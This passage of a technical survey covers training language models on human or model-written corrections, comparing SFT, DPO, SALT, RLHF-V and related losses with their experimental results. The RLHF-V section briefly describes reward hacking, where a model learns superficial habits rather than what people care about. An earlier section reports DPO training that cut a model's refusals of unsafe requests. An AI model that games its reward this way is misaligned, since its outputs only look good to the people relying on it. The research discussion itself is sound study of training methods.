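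Levenshtein distance can even be smaller between dissimilar texts than between similar ones. *PREDICT* (2024) gives an example with three summaries of an encyclopedia article on hot dogs, two of them haiku and the third a short sentence. By edit distance, one haiku was closer to the sentence than to the other haiku. Developers can also learn a score from corrections without using the distance measure. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) describes reward models that learn from professional writers' edits, treating each edit as an implicit preference. The system then uses the models' scores to choose the best of several edited versions of a paragraph.

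### When the correction becomes less probable

The DPO loss depends on the difference between two log-ratios, so very different outcomes can have the same loss:

| Log-ratio of the correction | Log-ratio of the draft | Correction's probability | Draft's probability | Loss at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | +1 | 55 times the original | 2.7 times | 0.554 |
| +2 | −1 | 7.4 times | 0.37 times | 0.554 |
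| −1 | −4 | 0.37 times | 0.018 times | 0.554 |

In the last row, training has made the right answer about the Danube less probable. The lost probability has to go to other answers, which may be no better than the draft. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They trained small models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, while "Yes" became more probable. They also used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

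Displacement is a particular worry for corrections, because Razin and colleagues found that it gets worse as the two answers become more similar, and a correction is usually very similar to its draft. However, the relevant similarity is in the model's internal representations. Measures based on shared words did not identify the harmful pairs, so having few edits doesn't show that a pair is harmful.

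One common remedy is to add an SFT term to the loss, which directly raises the correction's probability. The other is to leave out the pairs that the model represents most similarly, which worked better in Razin and colleagues' experiments on refusals. But leaving out corrections wastes work that people have already done, possibly including some of the best of it. *DCRM* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that the most useful pairs differ little overall but differ in the ways that matter, as the Danube pair does. It therefore seems sensible to try the SFT term first when human corrections are scarce.

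Developers can easily miss displacement if they only check how often the model ranks the correction above the draft. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that this accuracy, measured relative to the reference model, can improve while both answers lose probability. It is better to record the probability of the corrections during training and to read some of the model's new answers.

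### What the theory predicts

Misra and colleagues analysed when each signal should work. They begin with an assumption about how people edit, which they call the balance equation:

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^{*}(y' \mid x)}{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $q(y' \mid x, y)$ is the probability that a user who receives the draft $y$ turns it into $y'$. The ideal model $\pi^{*}$ best balances a low expected edit cost against closeness to the reference model. If the ideal model gives the corrected Danube sentence 1,000 times the probability of the draft, users must be 1,000 times as likely to turn the draft into the correction as to do the reverse. So users can make mistakes, but worse mistakes must be rarer.

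They also assume that a single edit to any draft has at least some chance, $\gamma$, of producing the best possible answer. A lemma then shows that repeated editing moves answers towards the ideal model. The balance equation implies that pairs of drafts and corrections follow the Bradley–Terry model. This justifies using DPO on corrections, even though a person wrote one text in each pair.

When a model is trained on the corrected answer as a whole, the ideal answer is the one people would edit least, which may not be true. If most reviewers mistakenly believed that the Danube flows into the Caspian Sea, the ideal model would output that claim.

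**Theorem 1** covers imitation. With enough corrections, the error of the SFT model is at most a small term that shrinks with more data, plus a term that does not shrink. In its simplest form, the second term is proportional to

$$(1 - \gamma) \times D(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \pi^{*})$$

where $D$ is the distance between the reference model and the ideal one, from 0 for identical models to 1 for models that never give the same answer. If $D$ is 0.5 and edits reach the best answer at least 90% of the time, the product is 0.05. If they do so only 10% of the time, it is 0.45.

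This error floor exists because SFT trains the model to imitate edited drafts, including the mistakes reviewers left in. Suppose half of the reviewers correct only the country and the other half correct only the sea. Even with unlimited data, a model that fits these corrections perfectly will always get one of the two wrong.

Theorem 2 covers preference learning and has no such floor. DPO needs only to learn that "Germany" beats "Austria" in one pair and "Black" beats "Caspian" in another, but it can combine the two corrections only if what it learns carries over to a sentence that appears in no training pair. The theorem therefore includes a coverage coefficient, which is large when the training pairs provide little information about the answers the trained model will produce. In the full version of the theorem, the number of corrections needed grows with the square of this coefficient,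 so doubling the coefficient requires four times as many.

Other work also finds that DPO depends on coverage. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that DPO can't guarantee any level of performance when the data cover only some of the relevant answers. DPO's loss doesn't constrain the model well outside the training pairs, so the model may produce answers that the reference model would never give. Reinforcement learning generates new answers during training and applies the penalty for moving away from the reference model to them too. Partial coverage is therefore enough for reinforcement learning, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026).

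Theorem 3 covers learning from edit cost. It assumes that the reference model gives reasonable probability to the ideal model's answers and that the cost function is simple, but it does not require the balance equation. Simplicity is measured by the Eluder dimension, roughly the length of the longest series of examples in which the cost of each one can still be hard to predict from the earlier ones. The cost is easy to learn if users only shorten long answers, because it then depends on length. When users correct facts, predicting the cost requires factual knowledge, so this signal is probably better suited to format and style.

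*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) illustrates how much a simple reward can help. It studies ordinary comparisons in which the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the error from learning a reward first can shrink as fast as $k \log d / n$, while the error from DPO is at least of the order of $d/n$. If 10 of 1,000 features are relevant and constants are ignored, $k \log d$ is about 69 and $d$ is 1,000, so DPO would need about 14 times as much data to reach the same error.

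Theorem 3 also relies on a cautious cost model. An ordinary cost model may be badly wrong about answers unlike the drafts it was trained on, and reinforcement learning will tend to find answers whose cost the model underestimates. Misra and colleagues therefore consider every cost function that fits the data about equally well and use the highest cost any of them gives. They say this is impractical to compute in general, and they did not run the method in their experiments.

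All three theorems give an amount of data that is sufficient, which may be more than a developer needs. The coverage coefficient and $\gamma$ are also hard to measure for a real product. The theory is more useful for predicting which changes in the data should help or hurt each method, and the experiments test some of those predictions.

### Experiments with simulated editors

Misra and colleagues tested the methods on summary and email tasks adapted from Gao and colleagues (2024). A language model, Qwen 3 32B, played the user and edited the drafts instead of a person.

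Each task used articles from four domains, and each domain had its own list of preferences. One list included bullet points, parallel structure and brevity, and another included a question-and-answer style. The editing model received the list, but the model writing the drafts received neither the list nor the name of the domain, so it had to learn from the edits which style to use for each kind of article.

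The drafts came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model by current standards. Misra and colleagues collected 20,000 edits for summaries and 10,000 for emails, and did so twice, with two kinds of editor. The thorough editor applied every preference on the list, while the partial editor applied a random selection each time. They then trained a model on each of the four data sets with SFT, with DPO, and with a combined loss

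$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{combined}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of imitation. The test consisted of 200 new articles, repeated with three random seeds. The test editor was always the thorough one, whichever editor had supplied the training data. The table gives the average edit cost, so lower is better:

| Training method | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
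|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Combined loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Picking among the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The results for SFT fit Theorem 1. On summaries, SFT nearly halved the edit cost when the training edits were thorough, but hardly changed it when they were partial. On emails, the difference was in the same direction but much smaller.

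DPO gave the best or joint best result on emails with both editors. On summaries with thorough edits, however, it did worse than no training, with 1.08 token edits per draft token against 0.95. Adding the SFT term to DPO, with the same data, reduced this to 0.21. For a 200-token summary, that is about 42 token edits, compared with 189 without training.

Misra and colleagues don't explain why DPO failed so badly there. Likelihood displacement is a plausible cause, especially since the SFT term helped so much, but they don't report the probabilities that would confirm it. Both DPO and the combined loss produced models that repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. The researchers cut off the repetition for every method before measuring the edits. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, since the combined loss had the same fault and still did best.

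The combined loss was not reliable either. On emails with partial edits it scored 0.49, the same to two decimals as without training, while DPO alone reached 0.34. Misra and colleagues suspect a poor choice of $\lambda$. They selected the settings for every method by the probability the trained model assigned to 200 held-out corrections. This is a natural test of imitation, but a model can assign the corrections a higher probability without producing answers that need less editing.

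The averages also don't show that the combined model sometimes missed the hidden preference completely. For example, it wrote a plain prose summary where the preference was for questions and answers, and used questions and answers where the preference was for foreshadowing and emojis. It had learned the styles but sometimes matched them to the wrong kind of article.

The researchers repeated the test with Llama 3.3 70B as the editor instead of Qwen. Most of the pattern held, so the trained models had not merely learned to match Qwen's way of editing. On summaries with thorough training edits, the cost was 0.85 without training, 0.49 with SFT, 0.97 with DPO and 0.18 with the combined loss.

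Both editors were language models working from an explicit list, and people are less consistent. The professional writers in the previous section often changed different passages of the same paragraph. The partial editor skipped preferences at random, so every preference turned up in some of the edits, but human reviewers tend to miss the same kinds of fault repeatedly, and some faults may never appear in their corrections. The hidden preferences were also about style and format, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether any of these methods would teach a model facts.

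### Picking a model during use

The last row of the table is a method for developers who don't know which signal suits their users. They train several models and let the users' edits decide between them. The method uses an upper confidence bound algorithm, a standard way to choose among options while still learning how good they are. It tries each model once. After that, in round $t$ it uses the model with the lowest value of

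$$\frac{C(\pi)}{N(\pi)} - \alpha \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(\pi)}}$$

where $C(\pi)$ is the total edit cost of model $\pi$ so far, $N(\pi)$ is the number of times the algorithm has used it, and $\alpha$ controls how much it explores. The fraction is the model's average cost. The square root is a bonus for models that have had few chances.

Suppose by round 100 the algorithm has used model A 80 times, with an average loss of 0.30, and model B 19 times, with an average loss of 0.40. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the values are 0.28 for A and 0.35 for B, so A writes the next draft because its value is lower. With $\alpha = 0.5$, they are 0.18 and 0.15, so B writes it. The algorithm doesn't change either model's parameters, so it can adapt to new users within a few hundred answers, far fewer than retraining would normally need.

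Misra and colleagues ran it with the SFT, DPO and combined models. It avoided the worst failures, such as DPO's 1.08 on summaries, but never beat the best single model. This is expected, since it has to try the worse models for some rounds to identify them. On emails with thorough training edits, its average of 0.42 was slightly above that of each of the three models. Since every draft came from one of those models, the difference must be chance, which shows how noisy results from 200 rounds can be.

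The researchers also measured how far each method fell behind the best one in its worst setting. The picking method had the smallest shortfall, 0.159, but the combined loss was practically tied with it at 0.161. Picking therefore helps by protecting against a bad choice of training method, but only if users are willing to edit the weaker drafts along the way.

### Evidence from human editors

Translation provides the missing human evidence, though in a narrower task. Berger and colleagues used 7,000 English–German examples from Wikipedia and 9,290 English–Russian examples from Microsoft's software texts, each with a machine translation and a person's correction. They trained a multilingual model, Tower-Base, with SFT, with a relative of DPO called IPO, and with combinations of the two. IPO aims for a fixed gap between the two log-ratios, so it doesn't keep pushing them apart as DPO does.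 The table gives scores out of 100 from XCOMET-XXL, a model that rates translations, here without a reference translation:

| Training | English–German | English–Russian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 65.1 |
| SFT | 97.0 | 93.6 |
| IPO | 97.2 | 72.9 |
| SFT and IPO losses together | 97.5 | 93.7 |
| SFT first, then IPO | 97.5 | 94.4 |
| SFT first, then both losses together | 97.6 | 94.8 |

The Russian results suggest that preference training can't easily teach a model a task it isn't already doing. The untrained model often translated its instructions instead of the text it was supposed to translate. IPO trained the model to rank corrections above drafts, but both could remain less probable than the wrong outputs it was already producing. SFT taught it the task, and preference training then added a smaller improvement.

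The German model could already translate, so both signals worked, and the order of training mattered less. After SFT alone, the model assigned a higher probability to the correction than to the draft in 62% of the edited test pairs, up from 58%. After SFT followed by IPO, the figure was 70%. The gains in the German scores are small, though, and no human evaluated the new translations.

Corrections also go out of date. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) wanted to train GPT-OSS 120B on about 24,000 English–Hindi post-edits from Amazon. Translators had made these corrections to the output of an older, much weaker system. The corrections were better than the new model's translations in some respects, such as following the company's style guide, but generally worse in others. They were also closer in wording to the old drafts than to the new model's output, because the translators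 had repaired those drafts instead of starting again.

The main measure was the share of translations that passed all seven quality checks by another language model. SFT raised it by 1.8 percentage points, and DPO lowered it by 0.4, which is within the noise. The team's own loss raised it by 14.9 points, and professional translators who judged a 2,000-segment sample found a gain of 13.8 points. This loss lowers the probability of both the old draft and the old correction, but it lowers the draft's probability more. To avoid damaging the model, it also penalises any drop in the probability of the new model's own original answer and limits how far the predictions may drift at each token.

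The improvement was mostly in style and fluency. The share of translations that passed the accuracy check fell by 5.4 points in the model's evaluation and by 3.5 points in the translators' evaluation. The errors the translators found were mostly minor untranslated passages. A developer who cares more about accuracy than style might not accept that tradeoff.

The study also shows that edit distance from old corrections can be a misleading measure of quality. The SFT model's translations needed the fewest edits to match the old corrections, because the model had learned to imitate them. The much better StalePO model's translations needed more edits than the untrained model's. Edit distance doesn't have this problem in Misra and colleagues' experiments, because their editor corrected each new draft afresh.

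### Choosing a signal

This evidence supports some working rules, though mostly from style and translation tasks:

- Start with SFT if reviewers usually finish the job and their corrections are better than what the current model writes. Misra and colleagues' thorough edits made SFT much more useful on summaries, and Dhaipule and colleagues themselves recommend imitation when the correction is a good target.
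- Don't start with preference training if the model can't yet do the task. In the Russian experiment, IPO alone left the model more than 20 points behind SFT.
- When edits are partial, keep the drafts and add a preference loss. On summaries with partial edits, the combined loss scored 0.36, against 0.93 for SFT. But train a DPO-only version for comparison, because it did better on emails.
- Use approved drafts for SFT and leave them out of the preference pairs, where they have no effect.
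- During DPO, stop and investigate if the corrections themselves become less probable. Razin and colleagues' model refused fewer unsafe requests after training that was meant to make it refuse more.
- Before reusing old corrections, compare a sample of them with the current model's answers. If the new answers are mostly better, imitation will teach the model some of its predecessor's habits.
- For now, use edit cost to compare or pick models rather than as the main training target. Misra and colleagues' theory suggests that training on it could need less data when the cost is simple, but they have not tested this. Measure it on fresh edits of new drafts, and check facts separately.

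## Giving extra weight to the words that were changed

SFT and DPO score an answer as a whole, although most of a correction repeats the draft. In the 20-word Danube answer, nearly half of the training push under SFT went to words the model already had right. This share is larger in longer answers. If the probabilities were the same and a reviewer changed two words in a 200-word answer, about 91% of the push would go to the unchanged words.

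The changed words may also carry most of the meaning. *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) gives an example from clinical notes in which the model's draft for two patients was just "chest pain". Clinicians changed one to "Confirms chest pain" and the other to "Denies chest pain". A loss that treats all words alike gives "Denies" no more importance than "pain".

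The developer has both the model's output and the human's correction and can see which words changed, so training can treat those words differently. Two methods from 2023 did this. Yao and colleagues developed SALT for clinical notes, and another team developed RLHF-V for descriptions of images.

### SALT

Sequence alignment (un)likelihood training (SALT) first lines up the draft and the correction with the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, which biologists have used since 1970 to compare proteins. The algorithm pairs the words of the two texts in order and leaves a gap where one text has a word the other lacks. In the paper's example, a user changes "patient takes one aspirin daily" to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". The alignment marks "patient" and "aspirin" as kept, "takes", "one" and "daily" as deleted, and "doesn't", "want", "to" and "take" as added.

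Training then raises the probability of kept and added words and lowers that of deleted ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SALT}} = -\sum_{\text{kept, added}} \log p_j \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\text{deleted}} \log (1 - p_j)$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to word $j$ after the words before it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Kept words count twice, once in the draft and once in the correction. (The equation printed in the paper would also penalise the added words. That contradicts the paper's own description and is presumably a slip.)

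Suppose the model gives "Austria" a probability of 0.6 in the Danube draft. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is $-\log 0.4 = 0.92$, and it falls to 0.11 when the probability falls to 0.1. SALT pushes a deleted word down in proportion to its probability, so the push fades as the word becomes less likely. DPO pushes a word in the draft down in proportion to 1 minus its probability, so the push is strongest for words that are already improbable, and it weakens only when the margin for the whole pair becomes large. SALT is therefore less likely than DPO to keep suppressing a word the model has already stopped using.

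The alignment can go wrong when a reviewer reorganises a text. If they move a correct sentence from the end to the beginning, the algorithm will mark it as deleted in one place and added in the other, and training will penalise words that nobody objected to. Yao and colleagues warn that complex edits can produce wrong penalties. Recording each change as the user makes it would help but takes more engineering.

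They tested SALT on notes from Abridge AI, whose software summarises conversations between doctors and patients. Ten physicians had recorded 215 conversations, and doctors and scribes had edited the resulting notes as part of their normal work, without special instructions. The training set came from 70 of these notes, split into 1,279 short passages. On average, the edits changed only 6.17% of the tokens. The model was T5-small, which the researchers had already trained on human-written notes from a separate set of conversations.

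The table shows ROUGE-1, a measure of how many words a new note shares with a reference note, out of 100:

| Training on the edits | Edited notes | Earlier type of notes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not scored | 36.07 |
| SFT | 57.77 | 34.27 |
| SALT | 58.39 | 34.79 |
| SFT, with earlier examples mixed in | 59.57 | 35.55 |
| SALT, with earlier examples mixed in | 60.43 | 36.26 |

SALT's advantage over SFT on the edited notes was only 0.62 points, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Mixing earlier examples into SFT gave a gain about three times as large, and it also recovered most of what the model had lost on the earlier type of notes. With T5-large, SALT scored slightly lower than SFT on the edited notes (63.47 against 64.28). However, clinicians had edited T5-small's drafts, so T5-large was learning from corrections of another model's mistakes.

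The last row of the table uses what the paper calls imitation edits. The researchers had the model draft a note for an old conversation, then treated the existing human-written note as a correction of that draft. This needs no new human work, but the two texts differ much more than a real draft and its correction, with 45.59% of tokens changed. To avoid penalising harmless differences in wording, the researchers ignored isolated changed tokens and dropped the pairs that differed most. This reduced the share of changed tokens to 19.07% and removed about a fifth of the data.

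A more direct test counts how many of the words that clinicians deleted or added appear in the model's output. After SALT, the model produced 5% fewer of the deleted words than after SFT, but also 7% fewer of the added words, which it should have produced more of. The results were better for medical terms, with 1% fewer of the deleted terms and 7% more of the added ones. When the researchers trained on the drafts alone, the model repeated 17% fewer deleted words but also used 18% fewer of the added ones, so penalizing the deleted words did not teach it to use what clinicians had added.

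Yao and colleagues also compared SALT with DPO on the same edits, using GPT-2, a small model from 2019. SALT scored 39.4 on ROUGE-1, SFT 38.1 and DPO 37.9 or 37.2, depending on $\beta$. They think DPO did poorly because it penalises the whole draft, even though most of the draft's words are also in the correction. By their measure, SALT ranked the correction above the draft more often than DPO did, in 59% of pairs against 48% or 53%, although only DPO trains on that ranking directly. The model was small and they tried only two settings of $\beta$, so this is weak evidence about how DPO would do today.

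### RLHF-V

In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to models that answer questions about images. They collected 1,400 prompts, mostly requests to do things like describe a picture in detail, and had a model called Muffin answer them. People then rewrote the false segments and left the rest unchanged. The corrected answers averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Of the corrections, 41.2% concerned objects, 20.3% positions, 16.5% numbers and 10.0% attributes such as colour. The rest concerned actions and other errors.

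They argue for corrections by distinguishing three ways a good answer can differ from a bad one. The first is what people care about, such as whether the dog is really in the picture. The second is a superficial habit that happens to go with good answers in the data, such as a favourite phrase, and a model that learns this habit is reward hacking. The third is random variation in wording, which is harmless but means that training needs more examples. Two separately written answers differ in all three ways. A correction that replaces only false segments removes most of the second and third differences, leaving mainly the one people care about.

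RLHF-V keeps the DPO loss but changes how it scores each text. Ordinary DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the words. RLHF-V takes a weighted average in which a changed word counts $w$ times as much as an unchanged one:

$$s(y) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{unchanged}} \log \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}) \;+\; w \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{changed}} \log \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of unchanged words plus $w$ times the number of changed words. Dividing by $N$ prevents the length of an answer from determining its score. The same formula applies to the draft and the correction, and to both the model in training and the reference model.

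The researchers used $w = 5$. In the Danube example, $N$ is $18 + 5 \times 2 = 28$, so the two changed words make up 10/28 of the score, or 36%, instead of 10%. Suppose training raises the log-probabilities of "Germany" and "Black" by 1 each, lowers those of "Austria" and "Caspian" by 1 each, and leaves the other words unchanged. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value in the paper, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.530. With $w = 1$, the same change would reduce it only to 0.644. The larger weight increases the effect of every changed word on the loss, including any the reviewer got wrong.

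The headline result is a 34.8% relative reduction in hallucinations, counting only errors about objects. People checked answers to 146 test prompts, and the share with an object error fell from 33.6% to 21.9%. The share with any error fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, so more than half of the answers were still partly wrong. GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading image model at the time, made errors in 45.9% of its answers to the same prompts. These rates from 2023 don't describe today's models, but the comparisons between training methods are still useful.

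The improvement didn't all come from corrections. Before using them, the researchers fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2, a large set of questions about images with short human answers. They also stopped cropping images at random during training, because cropping can remove an object that the text mentions and so teach the model to describe things it can't see. They tested these choices separately:

| Training | Object errors | Position errors | Number errors | Any error |
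|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 33.6% | 16.4% | 26.0% | 74.7% |
| VQAv2 only | 34.3% | 17.1% | 17.1% | 65.1% |
| VQAv2, then corrections with ordinary DPO | 21.9% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 57.5% |
| VQAv2, then corrections with $w = 5$ (RLHF-V) | 21.9% | 7.5% | 14.4% | 55.5% |
| RLHF-V with random cropping | 18.5% | 13.7% | 14.4% | 59.6% |

Half of the 19.2-point fall in answers with any error came from VQAv2, which involved no corrections. Adding the corrections with ordinary DPO accounts for another 7.6 points, and the extra weight for the last 2.0. Those 2.0 points are about three answers out of 146, which could easily be chance. The extra weight made no difference to object errors, and number errors were slightly more common with it. VQAv2 didn't help with object errors either, so their whole fall came with the corrections. RLHF-V therefore gives fairly good evidence for collecting corrections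 but very little for giving the changed words extra weight.

The corrections also seem to have made the model less likely to mention objects just because they usually appear in a certain kind of scene. Many image models, for example, report a person whenever an image shows a street. In four common scenes, including streets and kitchens, RLHF-V hallucinated frequent objects on average 1.7 percentage points more often than in images generally. The increase was 9.2 points for LLaVA 1.5, another open model, and 5.0 for GPT-4V. In GPT-4's ratings of general quality, RLHF-V scored higher than Muffin for conversation (93.1 against 89.3) but lower for detailed description (75.3 against 79.7) and complex reasoning (91.6 against 97.7).

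Corrections worked much better than imitating a stronger model. When the researchers fine-tuned their model on 1,200 image descriptions by GPT-4V, it mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, but the share of answers with any error rose from 55.5% to 75.3%, which undid the whole improvement. They attribute this to the model learning to give as much detail as GPT-4V without being able to recognize as much in an image. Corrections of the model's own drafts mostly stay at a level of detail the model can handle, although a reviewer who adds fine details could cause the same problem.

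### Corrections against comparisons

RLHF-V also did better than the model that Sun and colleagues trained on 10,000 comparisons. That model made some error in 72.6% of its answers and an object error in 37.7%. But the two teams started from different models, so the difference can't be attributed to the type of feedback.

Yu and colleagues therefore ran a fairer test, training their own model on 2,200 of Sun and colleagues' comparisons. With 200 corrections, the model reached about the same error rate as with the 2,200 comparisons, and it kept improving with more corrections. Sun and colleagues paid 30 cents per comparison, so corrections would be cheaper if each cost less than about $3.30. That seems achievable for a 64-word description, though the paper doesn't give the cost or time per correction.

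Even this test favours the corrections somewhat. People had corrected Muffin's own answers, while the comparisons were between answers from LLaVA, and a model probably learns more from feedback on its own mistakes. In a fairer test, one group would correct a model's answers and another would spend the same number of hours comparing answers from that model.

### Why DPO can fail on near-identical pairs

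Minimal corrections make DPO prone to likelihood displacement, described in the previous section, in which training lowers the probability of the better answer as well as the worse one. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* why this happens so easily when two texts share most of their words.

Let $g'$ be the gradient for the correction, meaning the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the correction's log-probability fastest, and let $g$ be the same for the draft. One step of DPO moves the parameters along $g' - g$, so the two log-probabilities change by approximately

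$$\Delta \log \pi(y' \mid x) \approx C\left(\lVert g' \rVert^2 - g' \cdot g\right), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y \mid x) \approx C\left(g' \cdot g - \lVert g \rVert^2\right)$$

where $C$ is a small positive number. The product $g' \cdot g$ is large when the same changes to the parameters would make both texts more probable, as with two nearly identical sentences. Suppose $\lVert g' \rVert^2 = 4$, $\lVert g \rVert^2 = 9$ and $g' \cdot g = 5$. Then the correction's log-probability falls by $1C$ and the draft's by $4C$. The gap grows by $3C$, so the loss improves, but the model has become less likely to give the right answer. If $g' \cdot g$ were only 1, the correction would gain $3C$.

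In practice the draft often has the larger gradient, and then both probabilities tend to fall. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that similar answers can also rise together. One training step that raised the probability of a preferred answer also raised that of a lightly edited copy, for example one with synonyms, although the copy wasn't in the training pair. A correction is itself a lightly edited copy of the draft, so lowering the draft's probability can lower the correction's too.

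Yuan and colleagues also worked out what happens word by word when the two texts differ in a single word in the middle:

- Before the difference, nothing changes, because the two pushes cancel.
- At the difference, the right word becomes more probable.
- After it, the shared words become less probable in the better answer.

In the Danube pair, training raises the probability of "flows east through ten countries" after "Germany" and lowers it after "Austria". These contexts are barely distinguishable to the model, so the two changes interfere. The proof assumes that the shared words start out more probable after the right word than after the wrong one, and it uses a much simplified account of how probabilities change. The total can fall further when the shared ending is longer.

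The researchers saw the same pattern in a small experiment, in which they trained GPT-2 to label the sentiment of short messages. When the two answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", the right answer became more probable. When both answers continued with the word "sentiment", the right answer's probability fell, and it fell further when both ended with "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the shared words were almost identical. However, the formula above didn't predict the fall in the longer cases, which the researchers thought was because it is only an approximation.

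Shared words are not the whole explanation, since displacement also occurred with the one-word answers "No" and "Never". Razin and colleagues identified the harmful pairs with a measure based on the model's internal representations:

$$\text{similarity} = h' \cdot h - \lVert h' \rVert^2$$

Here $h'$ is the sum of the model's internal vectors for the correction, and $h$ is the same sum for the draft. The expression has the same form as the condition for a fall in Yuan and colleagues' formula. A developer can compute it before training by running each pair through the model once.

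Pairs with a high value often had a rejected answer that was longer than the preferred one. This suggests that deletions may be riskier than replacements, since a reviewer who cuts a false sentence leaves a shorter text. The filter that protected refusals, mentioned in the previous section, used a version of the value that adjusts for length. It kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest values. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but beyond that the refusal rate dropped again. Those limits would leave between 70 and 210 of 1,400 corrections. The data in that experiment were unusually difficult because both answers were refusals in over 70% of the pairs, so an ordinary set of corrections might need much less filtering.

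Developers can see the problem during training by plotting the log-probabilities of the better and worse answers. Yuan and colleagues did this for Mistral 7B, trained on pairs of summaries. Under DPO, the two curves rose and fell almost in step while both drifted downwards and the gap between them widened. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the better answers also lose probability on test data, which the model hasn't trained on. With corrections, developers can plot the changed words separately from the shared words after them. If the probability of "Germany" is rising while that of the rest of the sentence is falling, the model is learning the correction but becoming less likely to produce the sentence around it.

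RLHF-V's weight only partly solves this problem. With $w = 5$, the 18 shared words still make up 64% of the Danube score, and those after the first change still receive opposing pushes. SALT avoids the problem because it raises the probability of kept words in both texts. Yuan and colleagues suggest a version of DPO that compares only the significant words, which the model learns to identify. With corrections, the model would have less to learn, because the reviewer's changes already mark those words.

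### Losses that protect the better answer

The simplest remedy is to make the loss grow when the better answer loses probability. DPOP, a variant from 2024, does this with one extra term. If $a'$ and $a$ are the log-ratios of the correction and the draft, its loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta (a' - a) - \lambda \max(0, -a')\big)$$

The last term is zero when the correction is at least as probable as it is under the reference model. In the previous section, log-ratios of +2 and −1 gave the same DPO loss as −1 and −4, 0.554 at $\beta = 0.1$. With $\lambda = 1$, DPOP leaves the first pair at 0.554 and raises the second to 1.10, so the two no longer have the same loss. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, DPOP and three other losses that explicitly support the better answer all raised its probability. The experiments didn't test whether the resulting summaries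 were better.

Training a model to make a correction more likely is a mistake if the model can already write something better. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes two losses. APO-zero raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one, which suits corrections that improve on what the model normally writes. APO-down lowers both probabilities, but lowers that of the worse answer more. It is meant for preferred answers that are worse than what the model now writes, like the old translation post-edits in the previous section. Dhaipule and colleagues' 2026 loss for those post-edits follows a similar principle.

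*SLIME* (2026) also protects the rejected answer. One term raises the probability of the better answer, and another penalizes the model when any word in the worse answer becomes extremely improbable. Rejected answers are often fluent and partly correct, so suppressing them too hard can damage grammar or reasoning that the model needs. This applies even more to a draft that a person has corrected, where 18 of the 20 words may be fine.

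### Models in place of the human corrector

By 2024, researchers were also replacing the people who supplied the feedback. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo make small improvements to 32,000 answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then trained Llama on the pairs. They tested it on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, on which the untrained model scored about 41%. The table gives the best gain in percentage points among 18 checkpoints saved during training:

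| Loss | First version of the test | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the revisions | +0.65 | +2.70 |
| DPO | +0.55 | +5.05 |
| APO-zero | +7.65 | +5.95 |
| APO-down | −1.05 | −1.20 |

APO-zero won both times, but its lead over DPO shrank from 7.1 points to 0.9, so the first result alone would exaggerate its advantage. Picking the best of 18 checkpoints by their test scores also inflates every method's score. APO-down failed, as expected, because GPT-4-turbo's revisions were better than what Llama normally wrote.

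The revisions differed more from their drafts than the Danube correction does. On average, a draft and its revision had 43% of their distinct tokens in common. When GPT-4-turbo instead wrote new answers from scratch, the overlap was 24%, and training on these pairs with APO-zero lowered the model's scores on the two versions of the test by 1.70 and 4.85 points. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that revisions work better because more of the differences in each pair are real improvements. This conclusion applies only to losses that compare two answers. SFT did better with the new answers than with the revisions.

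The RLHF-V team dropped corrections in its next project, *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The model being trained answers the same prompt several times. A language model splits each answer into separate claims, and an open image model judges each claim by answering a yes-or-no question, such as whether the clock reads around 11:20. The answer with fewer rejected claims becomes the preferred one. The method still finds errors claim by claim, but it trains on whole answers with DPO, in several rounds with new answers each time. People agreed with 96.7% of the preferences produced this way, against 66.7% when the image model judged whole answers.

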